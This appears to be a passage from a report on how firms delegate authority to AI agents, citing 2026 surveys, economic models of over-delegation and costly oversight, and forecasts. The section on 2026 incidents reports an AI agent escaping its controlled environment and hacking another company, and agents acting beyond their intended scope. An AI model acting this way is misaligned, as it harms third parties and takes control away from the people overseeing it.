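Paying a company's invoices generally falls outside both laws, so European firms have a legal reason to keep people in hiring decisions but mostly a commercial one to keep them in accounts payable. Hiring mistakes are already harder to reverse than payment mistakes, and this legal difference should further widen the gap in how readily firms delegate the two tasks.

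### How the incidents of 2026 affected firms

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026). Smaller failures are common. In a survey reported by Mascellino (*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026), about two-thirds of enterprises had seen an AI agent act beyond its intended scope.

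Firms did become more cautious that summer, at least in their answers to surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat. Plumb (2026) compares the July and August results in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let AI agents change the live systems that customers use if the changes passed automated tests, with no human review.

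| Organisations that deploy autonomous AI agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but the fall was even larger among them, from 88% to 61%. The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel, and the August one had only 140 respondents, so the true change could be much smaller. Plumb also notes that the data don't establish a cause. Possible causes include the Hugging Face incident and the respondents' own experience, since 61% of those whose organisations test AI before release had seen something pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

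The fall may also have come mostly from organisations dropping plans. In August, 32% of these organisations already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24% were only building towards allowing them. An organisation could leave the second group by shelving a project, without taking any authority away from an AI agent.

Adoption kept rising through the same months. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the third quarter found that 62% of American organisations were building, testing or deploying AI agents, up from 53% a quarter earlier. A company can add an approval step after an incident and still use more AI agents than before. The incidents seem to have had more effect on how much authority firms intended to give AI agents than on whether firms used them.

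Firms were cautious for other reasons too. Business Standard describes a 2026 report by Infosys and HfS Research on 500 large companies, in which almost 60% said their most advanced AI agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving AI agents broad access to sensitive data.

Surveys from the autumn give a different impression. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. These figures don't show that firms had become bold again by October, because acting without sign-off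 may mean sorting emails, while VentureBeat asked about live systems. They do suggest that many firms delegate small actions before they have good records of them.

### Whether competition makes firms delegate too much

A firm that waits for approvals may lose business to one that doesn't. If so, competition could push all firms to delegate more than is good for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* how this can happen when firms automate jobs.

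Suppose ten identical firms share a market. Automating a job saves a firm 30, before the cost of automating it, but the worker who loses the job spends 20 less on what the industry sells. That loss is spread across all ten firms, so the one that automates bears only 2 of it. The first job costs almost nothing to automate, and each further 1% of a firm's jobs adds 1 to the cost of automating the next. Each firm will therefore automate 28% of its jobs, the point where the next one costs 28. All ten would do best if they stopped at 10%. Compared with no automation, each firm gains 0.5 per job in its original workforce at 10% but loses about 1.1 at 28%. No firm can avoid this loss by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when the others automate.

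The result depends on the lost spending not coming back. Displaced workers have usually found other jobs in the past, and if they find them quickly, the 20 shrinks towards zero and the problem disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that finding new work may take long enough to matter. Their model is about jobs and not authority, but a firm that skips approvals could similarly gain all of the speed while others bear part of the harm from its mistakes.

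They also cite a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to motivate as AI gets more reliable. To see why this could happen, suppose a check takes effort that a reviewer values at $2. If one payment in ten is wrong, a reward of $20 for each error caught is enough to make her check, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, the reward has to be $2,000. A firm could plant false invoices to give reviewers something to find, but it would have to pay for that too, and a competitor might not bother.

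*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this concern to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people could gradually lose influence over these institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Each firm or government would have a sensible reason to delegate, because those that refused would fall behind.

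Competition should punish firms that delegate too much when they bear the losses themselves and the losses soon show up, as duplicate payments do within months. It works less well when the damage falls on outsiders or when every firm makes the same mistake at once, as in Tenev's model of workers who all skip the test. AI could also help people understand what is happening and defend their interests, but only if the systems served them faithfully and were not mainly controlled by the organisations they needed to resist.

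The frictions are a third reason for doubt. A manager who stalls an AI agent to protect her department also slows the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But defaults and new firms with few managers weaken that protection. The evidence from firms so far concerns matters such as code changes and job interviews, and we can infer very little from it about whether people could lose control of an economy.

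### How well firms predict their own use of AI

The accuracy of past forecasts of AI use helps show how far to trust forecasts of delegation. Firms' predictions of whether they would use AI six months later were within 2 percentage points of the truth on average, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. But at the beginning of 2025, only about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, as the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. An error of 2 points would be more than a fifth of that share, though the forecast turned out about right.

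Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the paper behind the bureau's summary, that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. Firms' forecast for spring 2026 was off by only about 1 percentage point, while a forecast that AI use would stay at the previous winter's 18% would have been off by about 3. However, firms in finance and professional services still underestimated their growth, according to TechInformed.

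These are totals, so individual firms could have been much less accurate. If 50 firms dropped their plans to adopt AI and 50 others adopted it unexpectedly, the total would still be right. Firms were also predicting whether they would use AI, which is easier than predicting what it would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries, and often found no clear link. For example, TechInformed reports no significant relative decline in labour's contribution to growth where firms had wanted to automate labour.

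Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo made predictions about AI technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "eerily accurate". His predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged.

### Five predictions

Together, the frictions suggest that firms will adopt AI agents quickly, delegate reversible actions first, and keep formal approval for much of the rest. Each prediction below has a figure that could refute it by the end of 2028.

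| Prediction | Latest figure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations will keep adopting AI agents quickly | 40% were scaling them up in 2026, according to Tinkoff and colleagues | Less than 50% in the 2027 edition of the survey |
| Most firms with AI agents will still require human review of changes to live systems | 32% allowed some unreviewed changes in August 2026, according to Plumb | More than 50% in August 2027 |
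| People will be involved in fewer of AI agents' actions, but few of those actions will be irreversible | 73% involved a person and 0.8% appeared irreversible, in Anthropic's records from early 2026 | In a repeat by the end of 2027, no fall in the first figure or a rise above 2% in the second |
| Most business customers will keep a supplier's default of automatic approval | None published | A large supplier reports that over half had turned it off a year after the change |
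| New firms built around AI will continue to have proportionally fewer managers | About 15% fewer, in *AI-Native Firms* | A gap of less than 5% among startups first funded in 2025–27 |

If the first prediction failed, Narayanan and Kapoor's view could still be right, and the failure would strengthen it. Failure of the second would be better evidence for fast diffusion than any growth in adoption, because firms would be giving up approvals they had deliberately kept. The second is also the least certain of the five, since answers to a closely related question in the same survey moved 19 points in one month. The fourth depends on a supplier publishing a number that it may prefer to keep private.
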